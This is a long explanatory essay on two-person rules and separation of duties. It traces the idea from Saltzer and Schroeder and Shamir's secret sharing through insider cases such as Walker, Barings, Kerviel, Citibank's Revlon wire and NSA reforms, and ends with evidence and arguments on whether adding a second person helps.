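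One of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles for designing protection, separation of privilege, is that a lock needing two keys is safer than a lock needing one. If different people, organisations or programs hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock. Saltzer and Schroeder credited Roger Needham, a British computer scientist, with pointing out in 1973 that this applied to computers, and they gave safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons as existing examples. In a computer, a program could also hold a key, which was new. For example, a payment might need both a manager's approval and confirmation from a separate program that the supplier is on an approved list.

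Two keys do little good if there is another way in, so a further principle required the system to check every access to every object.

### Who may change the permissions

A computer that controls access keeps a record of who may use each file. Somebody must be able to change that record when, for example, an employee falls ill and a colleague needs the budget file. Many designs used a hierarchy in which a department's administrator could change any permission in the department and a system administrator could change any permission on the system.

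Saltzer and Schroeder objected that nothing checked the people at the top. Outside computing, they pointed out, such powers usually came with conditions. A savings bank manager could pay a customer who had lost a passbook, but only after advertising the loss in a newspaper. They therefore discussed attaching a rule, which they called a prescript, to each list of permissions. When an administrator tried to change the list, the computer might do one of the following:

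- record who made the change;
- delay the change for a day;
- delay it until a second person attempted the same change, which they called a "buddy" system;
- delay it until a designated person sent a signal, as a court does when it issues an order.

The buddy system applies a two-person rule to granting permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder said that designers had hardly developed the idea. They were also wary of relying on a record alone, since a clever attacker may be able to erase it.

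### Splitting a secret

A two-person rule enforced by a computer works only if the computer waits for the second person, and someone who controls the computer may be able to skip that step. In *How to Share a Secret*, Shamir (1979) found a way to require several people without trusting software to count them. He split the key into pieces so that nobody has a usable key until enough people combine theirs.

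He started from a textbook puzzle. Eleven scientists want to lock up their documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet but no five can. With ordinary locks, every group of five needs at least one lock that none of them can open but each of the other six scientists can. There are 462 groups of five, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys.

Shamir replaced the locks with arithmetic. Suppose that a bank wants any two of its three officers to be able to recover a secret number, 7, and no officer to be able to do so alone. The bank picks another number at random, say 3, and draws the line

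y = 7 + 3x

The secret is the height of the line at x = 0. The bank gives the first officer the point (1, 10) on the line, the second (2, 13) and the third (3, 16), then destroys its own copy of the secret. Any two officers can draw the line through their points and read off its height at x = 0. For example, the line rises by 3 from the first officer's point to the second's, so its height at x = 0 is 10 − 3 = 7.

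An officer who has only the point (1, 10) can draw a line through it to any height at zero. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 10, and if the secret were 5, the slope would be 5. To make every secret equally likely, Shamir used arithmetic that wraps round at a prime number, as the hours on a clock wrap round at 12. With the prime 17, the secret and the slope each lie between 0 and 16. For each of the 17 possible secrets, exactly one slope gives a line through the officer's point, and the bank was equally likely to have picked any of those slopes. The officer therefore knows no more about the secret than a stranger does, whereas someone who holds half of a four-digit weapon code has far fewer codes left to try.

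To require k people instead of two, the bank uses a curve with k − 1 random numbers in it:

y = secret + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹

Any k points determine the curve, and k − 1 points leave every secret equally likely. If a bank splits a key into five pieces and requires three to recover it, it can still do so after a fire destroys two, and a thief who steals two learns nothing about the key. This reduces the conflict between "always" and "never" that troubled the designers of nuclear controls but does not remove it, because the five people holding the pieces can form ten groups of three, any of which might collude.

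Shamir suggested using the method to sign a company's cheques. Each executive carries a magnetic card with one piece of the signature key. A machine accepts any three cards, assembles the key, signs the cheque and destroys the key, so a disloyal executive needs two accomplices. Shamir observed that the machine contains no secrets between uses and so needs no protection against inspection. It must still be protected against alteration, because someone who tampered with it could keep a copy of the assembled key and sign alone from then on. The method also cannot ensure that the executives read the cheque before inserting their cards.

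One well-known use of secret sharing is to protect the internet's name system, which translates a website's name into the number computers use to reach it. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures, which let a computer detect a forged answer. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates the name system and has signed its top level since 2010. According to Pedersen, ICANN split a recovery key among people it calls trusted community representatives, and at least five of them must bring their smartcards together to use it. The representatives come from outside ICANN, which makes collusion with its staff less likely.

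Pedersen's claim that disabling DNSSEC would essentially stop web browsing worldwide is probably an exaggeration. The domain name system worked without signatures for more than 25 years, although computers that require a valid signature would have trouble until someone fixed the problem.

### The Walker spy ring

Secret sharing suits a key that people seldom need. The US Navy's communications posts used keys regularly, and the specialists who handled them could copy them. John Walker, a warrant officer, offered such keys to the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1967 and kept selling them until he retired from the Navy in 1976. He then relied on people who still had access. The CIA's *Ultra and the Walker Case* names Walker and his friend Jerry Whitworth, also a Navy communications specialist, as the main members of a ring that included Walker's brother and son. The FBI arrested them in 1985.

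The FBI estimated that Walker had compromised at least a million classified messages over more than 17 years (WRVO, 2014). Caspar Weinberger, then secretary of defense, concluded that the Soviet Union had made significant gains in naval warfare as a result (USNI News, 2014). The ring may have lasted so long partly because it made copies. A count can reveal that a clerk has stolen bonds, but Walker could put the key material back after copying it, so an inventory would have balanced every time. To prevent that kind of theft, a second person has to be present while the material is out of the safe.

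The Navy's first response was more conventional. The Christian Science Monitor's *US assesses and reacts to Soviet spy damage* lists cuts in the number of people with access to classified material, random briefcase checks, and an instruction that commanders personally evaluate their security officers. The Commission to Review DOD Security Policy and Practices published its official review, *Keeping the Nation's Secrets* (1985), later that year. Guidry (1985), in *Codes protected poorly, Pentagon panel warns*, quoted the commission's finding that the armed services had "no special eligibility criteria" for people who handled cryptographic material. The services formally monitored only people with access to nuclear weapons for trustworthiness and stability, so they had a working model for dealing with dangerous insiders but had not applied it to people who handled codes.

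A reader who signed as Boyd wrote in a comment on a blog post by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2005) that the two-person rule came after the arrests. Boyd recalled having to deal with the aftermath. He wrote that cryptographic material then required two-person control and that everyone "up and down the line" had to be in one of two groups, which he called a "scheduling nightmare". This is one person's memory after twenty years, so it is better evidence of what working under the rule was like than of exactly when or why the Navy adopted it.

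The rule might not have stopped Walker, since he found three people willing to help him and a colleague might have agreed too. But he would have needed an accomplice on the same shift in the same room, and every colleague he approached might have reported him.

### Following a purchase through a computer

Walker's crime was revealing secrets, and military computer security concentrated on preventing that. Businesses worry at least as much about employees who falsify records. In April 1987 David Clark, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, proposed a model of computer security based on how accountants prevent fraud. It attracted enough interest that 38 specialists met that October to test it. Katzke and Ruthberg (1989) published the results in *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

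In the Clark-Wilson model, users can change important data only by running approved programs, each of which makes a complete and consistent change or none at all. A program that takes $500 out of one account, for example, must also put $500 into another. The computer keeps a list of permitted combinations of user, program and data, and blocks everything else. It also verifies each user's identity and logs every operation.

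Purchasing was the workshop report's example of separation of duties, with a different person for each of four steps. Suppose that an office wants ten printers:

| Step | Only person who may run the program | What the program records |
|---|---|---|
| Requisition | Office manager | A request for ten printers |
| Purchase order | Purchasing agent | An order to a supplier, linked to the request |
| Receipt | Receiving clerk | The number of printers that arrived |
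| Payment | Accounts clerk | A payment, if the order and the receipt agree |

A purchasing agent might place the order with a friend's company that never delivers anything. The payment program will find no receipt, and the agent cannot create one, because the computer does not let purchasing agents run the receipt program. The fraud works only if the receiving clerk joins in or makes a mistake.

However, the computer cannot check what actually arrives at the loading dock. If the receiving clerk enters ten printers when eight arrived, the records will agree with one another and still be wrong. One of the working groups compared the remedy to the slips that auditors send to confirm that the other party to a transaction received what the books show.

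Clark and Wilson divided their rules into those the computer enforces and those people have to certify, and put separation of duties in the second group. The computer can enforce a list of who may run which programs, but a person has to judge whether the list divides the work properly. If a security officer gives the purchasing agent access to the receipt program, the computer will enforce the bad list as strictly as a good one. For a similar reason, the person who writes the purchasing software should not be able to use it on live data. The specialists thought the model was a useful first approximation but neither fully consistent nor complete, and some doubted that anyone could verify it for large systems.

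They also discussed how to measure the strength of a division of duties, and ranked dual control, such as two people typing in identical data, as the weakest form. The strongest form gives parts of the task to many people whose motives and abilities differ as much as possible, so that the pairs who could defeat the check are the least likely to want to. Organisations could also assign people to transactions at random, rotate them without warning, and reduce the value that any one worker handles. In the simple model of a check, all but the last of these measures aim mainly to lower c, the risk of collusion.

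#### Mutually exclusive roles

A company with thousands of employees cannot easily maintain a separate list of permissions for each one. Administrators therefore group permissions into roles, such as purchasing agent or accounts clerk, and assign people to the roles. Two roles are mutually exclusive if the computer prevents one person from using both. Under the definition Pedersen quotes, a user may not have both roles active at the same time.

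Taken literally, that definition leaves a gap. A purchasing agent could place an order in the morning, log back in as an accounts clerk that afternoon, and pay for it. A company can close the gap by never giving anyone both roles, but a small office may need people to cover for each other. The alternative is a dynamic rule, under which an employee may do either job but not both on the same purchase. The computer then has to keep a record of who carried out each earlier step.

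Nash and Poland, of the British firm Gamma Secure Systems, described a dynamic policy in commercial use that the mechanisms in the US Defense Department's security criteria could not implement on their own. They also examined a widely used product for financial transactions that enforced a sensible separation of duties but did not follow the rules of the published Clark-Wilson model.

All of these schemes rely on each user account belonging to a different person. The workshop's group on authentication wanted each person to have only one identity within a system. Otherwise, an employee with two accounts could approve their own work, as the New York company secretary did in the 1880s.

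### Making two administrators do the same work

The people who maintain a computer usually have far more power over it than those who use it for purchasing. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for the Soviet Union, administered some of the FBI's counterintelligence computers and could look up whether he was under investigation. Potter, Bellovin and Nieh cited his case in their 2009 paper *Two-Person Control Administration*, which presented a system called ISE-T ("I See Everything Twice"). ISE-T applies something like the 1975 buddy system to nearly everything an administrator does.

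Under ISE-T, administrators cannot change the real machine directly. Two administrators each get a separate copy of it and carry out the same task there, such as installing a program. The software records every file each one adds, alters or deletes, then compares the two sets of changes, including the files' contents, owners and permissions. If the changes match, the software applies them to the real machine. If they differ, it shows both administrators the differences so they can confer and try again.

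Potter and colleagues tested the comparison with nine experienced computer users and eleven tasks. Ten were routine, and the last was to plant a back door, a hidden way to get full control of the machine later. The users could put it wherever they liked, and no two chose the same method and place, so the comparison flagged every back door.

The routine tasks were surprisingly hard to match. Installing a program for secure remote access creates a random key, so two honest administrators can never produce identical results. When users edited a settings file, some added a comment and others did not. Potter and colleagues count eight of the ten routine tasks as equivalent. That is slightly generous, because they describe users whose changes differed on two of those eight. In a company, frequent false alarms would waste time, and administrators might start treating mismatches as a nuisance.

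ISE-T greatly reduces the miss rate, m, for changes to files, because nobody has to notice anything suspicious in a colleague's work. But it does not reduce c, since two administrators who agree on a name and location for a back door will produce matching changes, and the software will install it. Pedersen makes the same point, which the test did not examine because the users did not work together. ISE-T is close to the duplicate data entry that the specialists of 1987 had ranked lowest, and administrators on the same team may well have similar motives and friends.

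ISE-T can also fail without a willing accomplice. After a mismatch, a dishonest administrator could tell an honest colleague that an extra file is part of the standard installation, and the colleague might add it. If both administrators download the same corrupted program, their copies will match, which is a common-mode failure.

Potter and colleagues acknowledged that doing all the work twice would be too expensive for many companies. They offered a cheaper version in which one administrator works alone and the software logs every change with the number of the request that prompted it. An auditor can later compare the changes with the requests. But the changes take effect immediately, so a back door may be in use before anyone reads the log.

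### Who administers the enforcing system

Software enforces two-person rules more consistently than people do. Vault attendants around 1904 bent the two-key rule out of politeness, but a payment program that requires a second person's approval still requires it when the first person is senior, charming or in a hurry. This strictness can cause problems in an emergency, so designers often have to provide an override. Potter and colleagues suggested letting a lone administrator act at once and having the second administrator audit the changes on returning.

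Separation of duties fails if someone can change or bypass the program that enforces it. Potter and colleagues noted that dividing administrators into separate roles doesn't work if one of them can replace the part of the system that keeps the roles apart, a weakness that security researchers had described in the 1970s. Katzke and Ruthberg's specialists similarly concluded that the Clark-Wilson model needs a trustworthy operating system. Without one, an employee can use a low-level tool to change the purchasing records directly, bypassing the list of who may run which program.

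Organisations have often left this control with very few people. In 2008 Terry Childs, a network administrator for San Francisco, was the only person with the access keys to the city's network. Pedersen recounts that Childs shut the city out for weeks and at first refused to give up the keys even after his arrest, before eventually handing them to the mayor in person. Route Fifty's *Can the two-man rule foil insider threats?* (2013) reported that the National Security Agency had at least 1,000 system administrators when it turned to a two-person rule that year, after Edward Snowden's leaks. The same problem arises for any valuable file, including the weights of an AI model, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

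An organisation can require two administrators to approve changes to the system that enforces separation of duties, but it must still trust whoever maintains the machine that counts the approvals. Adding another layer of software means trusting whoever runs that layer. At some point people have to guard a physical object. ICANN, for example, combines secret sharing with smartcards locked in safes, in a room that opens only to people with the right card, code and biometrics.

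## Failures of dual control in banks and intelligence agencies, 1983–2025

Two loyal guards may still open a vault for thieves if they are threatened. Early on 26 November 1983, six robbers entered the Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow, where the company had divided the vault combination between two guards. The gang poured petrol over the guards and threatened to set it alight unless they gave up their numbers. By the usual account, one guard was too frightened to remember the numbers for the safes inside the vault. This made little difference because about three tonnes of gold lay in boxes on the vault floor. The haul was worth roughly £26 million.

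A third guard, Anthony Black, had let the gang in and told them which colleagues knew the combination. Split knowledge prevented Black from taking the gold by himself, but he could still tell the robbers whom to threaten. Courts jailed him and two of the robbers. Police never recovered most of the gold.

In December 2004, the vault of the Northern Bank in Belfast opened only if two managers worked together. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes how thieves dressed as policemen came to the managers' homes, took their families hostage and made the two men help empty the vault of £26 million. Prosecutors later charged one of the managers with being a willing participant, but the court acquitted him. After the robbery, the bank reduced the thieves' gain by withdrawing its own banknotes and issuing new ones in different colours, which made much of the haul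 hard to spend.

Coerced keyholders raise c in the simple model just as disloyal ones do. A gang that can kidnap one keyholder's family can usually kidnap two, so adding a third keyholder at the same branch gives little extra protection. Making staff at the branch unable to comply helps more, for example with a time lock that nobody can override or a code held by someone in another city. Banks also can't rely on screening to solve this problem because, as Bunn and Sagan point out, no background check can stop people from protecting their families.

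### One person in both roles

Barings, a London merchant bank, put Nick Leeson in charge of both the traders in its Singapore office and the clerks who settled and recorded their trades. When these duties are properly separated, a clerk compares the trader's records with the exchange's statement and asks about any mismatch, but the clerks in Singapore took their instructions from Leeson. From July 1992 he hid losing trades in account 88888, which was nominally for correcting errors, and he had a programmer leave the account out of most of the reports sent to London.

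The one trace of his losses that Leeson could not control was his need for cash. An exchange demands cash from anyone whose positions are losing money, so he had to keep asking London for funds. He said much of the money was for clients' trades. London staff could have found that the clients owed far less by comparing the payments with the clients' accounts, but nobody completed that comparison. Internal auditors visited Singapore in the summer of 1994 and warned that Leeson could override the controls because he ran both trading and settlement. They recommended that he give up the settlement work, but he was still in charge of it when the bank collapsed in February 1995.

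Human Factors 101's *Barings Bank* puts the loss at £827 million on 27 February and £927 million after the bank closed out its positions. A quarter of the loss arose on a single day. A yearly audit is a poor defence against losses that grow this fast, even if the auditors correctly identify the weakness, as they did at Barings.

Lord Eatwell, opening a House of Lords debate on the official inquiry, listed Leeson's concealed trading and "a total management failure at Barings" among the causes of the collapse (Hansard, 1995). Leeson committed the fraud, but his managers had made him both the agent and the checker, which fixes c at 100% regardless of anyone's character.

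The Dutch group ING bought Barings for £1. In September 1998 the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, made the separation of conflicting duties one of its principles for internal control. Smaller organisations, including the city of Dixon, Illinois, continued to combine such duties. Dixon's comptroller embezzled from the city's accounts until 2012.

### False answers to honest checkers

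Société Générale, a large French bank, separated its traders from the staff who checked their trades. Jérôme Kerviel had worked on that staff before he became a trader, so he knew what they looked for and when.

His job was to trade in products where one position largely cancelled the risk of another. From 2005 he also placed large unauthorised bets on whether shares and stock-market indices would rise or fall. Société Générale's internal investigation report, *Mission Green* (2008), reconstructs his methods. If he bought €1 billion of index futures, for example, he could enter a fictitious sale of the same size, and the risk system would show almost no net exposure. His manager regularly checked the desk's net risk against its €125 million limit, and the desk generally appeared to be within it.

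A bank should discover a fictitious trade when it asks the other party to confirm it. Kerviel therefore favoured trades with a delayed start date, which by market practice the parties confirmed only a few days before that date. He cancelled each one before confirmation was due and entered another. The investigators counted 947 fictitious trades of this kind. The bank had no control for checking cancelled trades.

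He also had to hide his profits, which would have been as suspicious as losses. On 1 March 2007 he recorded a fictitious purchase of 2,266,500 SolarWorld shares at €63 each and a fictitious sale of the same number at €53. Together the trades left no net position but created a false loss of €22.7 million, which offset part of a real gain.

FX Markets' *Kerviel acted alone* reports that internal monitors raised alarms 93 times and that staff were too ready to accept Kerviel's explanations. He would cancel or alter the trade, offer a technical reason, or, on seven occasions, produce a forged email. The discrepancy then disappeared from the checker's screen, and under the procedure the checker's task was finished. Because he varied the types of fictitious trade, the questions came from different departments, and no single department saw how many there were.

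A trading assistant who handled Kerviel's trades but belonged to a separate division was one of the people best placed to notice the fraud. The assistant entered almost 15% of the fictitious trades, and on 31 December 2007 sent Kerviel an email whose subject line gave a figure close to his hidden profits. Société Générale's investigators reported signs of collusion but could not question the assistant, and the investigating judges later sent only Kerviel to trial. Even if the assistant was innocent, their involvement weakened the check. When another department asked about a discrepancy in July 2007, the assistant passed on Kerviel's explanation unchanged, so it appeared to the department to come from someone independent of the trader.

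Supervision was weak as well. Between January and April 2007 Kerviel's desk had no immediate manager, and in March he approved the earnings of his own main trading account. The next manager did not look through the database of individual trades. The investigators thought that doing so would have exposed the fraud. A holiday would have put somebody else in charge of Kerviel's positions, but he was reluctant to take one. Senior staff raised this four times without effect.

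By 18 January 2008 Kerviel had bet €49 billion on a rise in stock indices. The bank discovered the fraud through eight fictitious trades he had used to hide his 2007 profits. He had recorded them as trades with another part of the bank, then in early January changed the other party to a small outside broker. When accountants calculated how much capital the bank needed in case its trading partners defaulted, the figure for this broker was enormous. Kerviel told them the true partner was a different firm and supplied another forged email. That weekend the bank contacted the firm and learned that the trades did not exist. Selling the real positions lost the bank €6.4 billion, or €4.9 billion after subtracting his earlier profits.

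The investigators concluded that control staff had mostly followed their procedures, although the bank had an obvious interest in that finding. Accountancy Age's *Bank of France governor slams SocGen's controls* quotes the governor, Christian Noyer, as saying that none of the controls seemed to have worked as they should. The two accounts are compatible. Most checkers completed the steps assigned to them, but those steps almost never caught a trade that Kerviel cancelled early and could explain plausibly. The only check whose answer he could not supply himself was asking the supposed trading partner.

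Afterwards the bank drew up new controls, which the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers reviewed. According to Baseline, they included biometric security. Biometric security may have been worthwhile in general but had little to do with the fraud, since the investigators had no evidence that Kerviel used a colleague's login without that person's knowledge. In 2016 a French appeal court cut the damages he owed from €4.9 billion to €1 million because the bank's own failings had contributed to the loss.

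### Three approvals and one misunderstanding

On 11 August 2020, Citibank sent almost $900 million of its own money to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon through an honest mistake. According to Judge Jesse Furman's decision in *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2021), Citibank administered a loan to Revlon and meant to pass on $7.8 million in interest. Its software made this awkward, and the easiest method was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then direct the principal, about $894 million, to an internal "wash account" so that it would not leave the bank.

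The bank used a "six-eye" procedure, which added a third person to the four-eyes rule. A "maker" entered the payment, a "checker" reviewed it, and an "approver" gave final consent. To keep the principal inside the bank, the maker had to enter the wash account's number in three fields: FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL. He filled in only PRINCIPAL. The checker and the approver both passed the entry because all three men believed, contrary to the bank's manual, that one field was enough.

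The software then warned the checker that money was about to leave the bank, but the warning did not show the amount. He expected $7.8 million to leave, so he clicked "yes".

All three approvers shared the same misunderstanding, a common-mode failure, and a fourth with the same training would probably have agreed too. Citibank needed a check that did not depend on anyone's understanding of the three fields, and it already had the figures for one. Shortly before the payment, it sent each lender a statement of the interest due. One lender's statement listed $29,544.59, but Citibank paid that lender $3,411,436.99. A program that compared the two amounts before releasing the money would have stopped the transfer.

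A comparison of this kind did reveal the error, but only the next morning, when the checker was doing a routine reconciliation of the previous day's expected and actual payments and found large discrepancies. He had missed the mistake on the entry screen but noticed it at once in the reconciliation, because he now had a record of where the money had gone. Even then, the approver first told colleagues that the software was broken, and the team took some hours to accept that they had filled in the form wrongly.

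Some lenders returned the money, but ten investment firms refused to give back more than $500 million. Judge Furman ruled in February 2021 that they could keep it. He thought it would have been "borderline irrational" for them to suspect that such a sophisticated bank had made this kind of mistake. An appeals court reversed the decision in September 2022 because the loan had not been due until three years after the payment, as Claims Journal's *Citigroup Wins Appeal Over Mistaken $500 Million Revlon Wire Transfer* (2022) reports. By then lenders had added "erroneous payment" clauses to their contracts. Vinson & Elkins' *Second Circuit Determines Agent's Mistaken Payment of Principal to Lenders* describes these clauses, also known as "Revlon blockers", which were meant to prevent a repeat of the first ruling. Like the Northern Bank's new banknotes, they limit the damage from an error but do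 not make it less likely.

In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280, the Financial Times reported in February 2025. An employee had used a rarely needed backup screen on which the amount field already contained fifteen zeros, and had not deleted them. A second employee, whose job was to check the entry, approved it. A third noticed a problem with the bank's balances about 90 minutes after the payment was posted, and the bank reversed it within hours. No money left Citigroup. The bank said its other controls would have stopped any from leaving, and that it was working to automate manual steps.

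In the Revlon case, the approvers misunderstood a confusing form. In the 2024 case, the second employee only had to notice an absurd number, so the cause was probably inattention, though the employee may also have relied on others to catch mistakes. An upper limit in the software would have been a better safeguard against this error than another human approver. Both errors were found when somebody compared balances, and the bank's main advantage in 2024 was that the money had not left the bank.

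### The NSA's rule on paper and in its server rooms

John Walker's case showed that an inventory cannot reveal that someone has copied a file, so intelligence agencies have to rely more than banks do on preventing theft. In June 2013, after leaks by Edward Snowden, a contractor who had administered the National Security Agency's computer systems, the agency's director announced to Congress a two-person rule for system administrators. The agency also planned to require two people for access to its server rooms.

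The Pentagon's inspector general examined seven of the NSA's new security measures in a report of August 2016, which The New York Times obtained the following year. The auditors found that the agency had at least partly introduced two-person access to its data centres and machine rooms, but that staff had not consistently locked the server racks. The agency had not effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access or the number authorised to move data out of its systems, and it had not fully deployed the software meant to monitor privileged users. It could not show how many people had been authorised to transfer data before the reforms, because the spreadsheet listing them had become corrupted.

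That last detail is serious because an organisation that does not know who holds a power cannot verify that each holder has a partner when using it. The unlocked racks also matter, since they leave the door of the room as the only barrier. In 2018, five years after the director's announcement, the NSA's inspector general reported that the agency was still not applying two-person access properly in data centres and equipment rooms. The published findings do not show that anyone stole secrets through these gaps, so they are evidence of how slowly a large agency carries out such a rule, but not much evidence of how well the rule works once it is in force.

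### Loyalty, screening and ignored warnings

Bunn and Sagan wrote their guide for managers of nuclear facilities but drew on examples involving banks, armies, bodyguards and spies. One of their main complaints is that organisations with carefully selected staff talk so much about loyalty that managers come to believe insider threats arise only in other organisations.

On 31 October 1984 two Sikh bodyguards, one of them a long-serving favourite, acted together to kill Indira Gandhi, the prime minister of India. In June her government had attacked Sikh separatists occupying the Golden Temple in Amritsar. After a series of death threats, officials strengthened the guard at her residence, mainly against attackers from outside. Some suggested moving Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter, but Gandhi refused, saying she could not claim to be secular if she removed people of one community from her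 own house.

Her objection had some force, since the proposal treated every Sikh guard as a suspect and nearly all of them were presumably loyal. But the same event had given both men a motive, which is what matters most for a two-person rule. Each might have stopped a lone assassin, but neither was a safeguard against the other. Bunn and Sagan cite a database in which guards were responsible for 41% of insider thefts at guarded facilities outside the nuclear industry. The figure shows that adding guards increases the number of people who need checking, though not that guards are less honest than other employees, because they may also have the most opportunity, often at night and with few witnesses.

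The guide also gives reasons to doubt background checks. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for the Soviet Union, passed lie detector tests. Leonid Smirnov, who stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Russian plant in 1992, had worked there for many years and had his employers' trust.

Continuous monitoring, which the armed forces use to catch what early screening misses, fails when colleagues see warning signs and do not report them. Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, spent years defending suicide bombing in front of peers and supervisors before he killed thirteen people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. Removing him would have required a long and unpleasant procedure, and the Army was short of officers with his training. His supervisors also knew he would soon transfer to another base. They wrote him positive reviews, a practice soldiers call "packaged for export". Two offices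 of an FBI-led task force each believed the other was watching his emails to a foreign extremist. In a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems, 97% had already worried supervisors or colleagues.

The 97% figure covers only people known to have attacked, and leaves out the many employees who worry their colleagues but never harm anyone. A manager who treated every warning as proof would accuse many innocent people. The case for reporting is that a warning can justify a closer look, which harms innocent employees much less than dismissal.

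Bunn and Sagan mention a survey of nuclear security experts in which most considered a single insider a highly credible threat, but none said the same of several insiders working together. Yet conspiracies made up about 10% of the crimes in the database mentioned above, and in 1998 a group of insiders at a Russian weapons facility tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb.

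Several of the guide's other examples concern safeguards that people trusted without testing:

- A study of 120 types of tamper-evident seal found that all of them could be defeated without the usual inspection revealing it, in about five minutes on average.
- A Russian institute switched off its more sensitive radiation detector every Thursday, because work in the next building set it off. Every insider knew which day to choose.
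- At the Y-12 nuclear complex in Tennessee, a new alarm system gave ten times as many false alarms as the old one. In 2012 guards failed to respond promptly while an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters passed four fences and hammered on a building full of weapons-grade uranium.
- Years earlier, managers at the same site had told guards up to three weeks in advance which buildings a mock attack would target. The guards scored "outstanding", and the contractor collected bonuses.

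The finding about seals weakens the case for using them in place of a second person, which the US Air Force allows, although it does not rely on seals alone. The mock attacks show how audits can fail. Their scores were worth very little as evidence because the contractor's managers helped produce the result that determined the contractor's pay.

### Workplaces that expect theft

Managers at casinos and addictive-drug manufacturers assume that some employees will try to steal, because cash, chips and opioid pills are small, valuable and easy to sell. Matthew Bunn and Kathryn Glynn studied both industries in 2013 as possible models for nuclear security. Both combine constant video surveillance and frequent counting with rules that require two or more people, preferably from different departments.

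In tribal casinos in the United States, players' cash goes into a locked box under each gaming table. Federal standards required people from at least two departments to be involved before anyone could obtain the keys to the stored full boxes, apart from the team that counts the money. Larger casinos needed at least three employees to do the counting, all independent of the transactions being counted, and managers had to rotate them so that the same three did not always work together. A dealer who wanted to steal from the box would need help from people with different supervisors and possibly different friends. Drug makers apply the same idea to vaults that hold controlled substances, and compare the quantity entering each stage of production with the quantity leaving it.

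Mixing departments lowers c, much as the computer-security specialists of 1987 proposed, and the count lowers the miss rate by giving an honest checker something definite to compare. The rules also apply to everybody, so a manager can use them without accusing anyone, which may matter for morale. Bunn and Sagan report that 92% of the computer saboteurs in the study mentioned above acted after a dismissal, dispute or other bad experience at work, which suggests that a company could create insider threats by treating particular employees as suspects.

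Small thefts are common in casinos, so managers find out fairly often which controls fail. An intelligence agency cannot learn this as often, because it may see only one serious case in a decade.

### What fraud investigators report

A survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, is the largest regular source of figures on dishonest employees. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. More than one person took part in 49% of the cases.

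| People involved | Share of cases | Median loss | Median duration | Loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 | 12 months | $4,600 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 | 12 months | $10,400 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 | 12 months | $27,000 |

Among the cases that investigators eventually solved, groups did not escape discovery for longer than individuals, but they took more money in the same time. ACFE suggests that this is partly because people working together can get around controls that would stop one person. That is plausible, but the size of a theft may also affect how many people take part, since a large theft may need more people or offer enough money to be worth sharing.

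The 49% is far above the 10% in the database that Bunn and Sagan cite, mostly because the two sources count different things. The older database covers crimes chosen for their resemblance to attacks on nuclear facilities, while ACFE includes ordinary corruption, such as a purchasing manager taking bribes from a supplier, and counts the supplier as a participant. Neither percentage is an estimate of c, because an employee's accomplice may not be the person assigned to check that employee, and many lone thieves may have had no checker at all. In a third of cases, respondents named a lack of internal controls as the main weakness, and in another 19% they named an override of existing controls.

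Formal checkers found fewer frauds than informal ones. Tips exposed 43% of the cases, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Internal audit was next at 15%, then management review at 13%. Dividing a task may therefore help in a way that the simple model leaves out, because more people see the work and can notice something odd, whether or not their approval is required.

Screening looks as weak in this survey as it does in Bunn and Sagan's guide. Employers had run background checks on 64% of the perpetrators before hiring them, and 88% of those checks had found nothing wrong. About 84% of perpetrators showed at least one behavioural warning sign, most often living beyond their means, but the survey did not measure how often honest employees show the same signs.

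ACFE also compares losses at organisations with and without each of eighteen controls, which do not include separation of duties. Median losses were 50% lower at organisations with surprise audits ($74,000 against $149,000), and the frauds lasted eight months instead of sixteen. Losses were 49% lower at organisations with job rotation or compulsory holidays, which might have exposed Kerviel, but only 27% of the organisations used them.

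These are correlations. An organisation that pays for surprise audits probably also has better managers and accounts, and the comparison does not separate the effects. Each investigator described only the largest case he or she had recently examined, and only if the investigation was complete and the culprit reasonably certain, so the survey omits undetected frauds and every fraud that a control prevented. This selection could even make a good control look harmful. If a company divided its duties so well that no employee could steal alone, the only frauds left to report would be conspiracies, which tend to be large, and its median loss might be higher than that of a careless competitor with many small thefts. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem by assigning people to work alone or with a partner, but the stakes are much smaller.

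## Experiments and arguments on whether a second person helps, 2004–2026

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, expert witnesses urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could make the sites less secure. Engineers add spare components because independent parts rarely fail together. If a car has two independent brake circuits and each fails one time in ten, both fail together only one time in a hundred. But guards know about each other and may slack off, and one of them may be working for the attackers. Managers who feel well protected may also take more risks. These objections apply to any rule that adds a second person.

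### When more guards give less security

Sagan illustrated common-mode failure with aircraft engines, in a passage reproduced in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*. An extra engine can keep a plane in the air when the others stop, but it can also catch fire and destroy them. Sagan assumed that 40% of engine failures take all the other engines with them. Suppose, for illustration, that each engine has a 10% chance of failing on a flight, which is far worse than any real engine. It then has a 4% chance of failing catastrophically and a 6% chance of merely stopping, so with n engines

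chance of losing the aircraft = (1 − 0.96ⁿ) + 0.06ⁿ

The term in brackets is the chance that at least one engine fails catastrophically, and the last term is the chance that all of them merely stop. The total is 10% with one engine, about 8% with two, 12% with three and 15% with four. According to Sagan, Boeing used this kind of analysis when it gave the 777 two engines instead of three or more.

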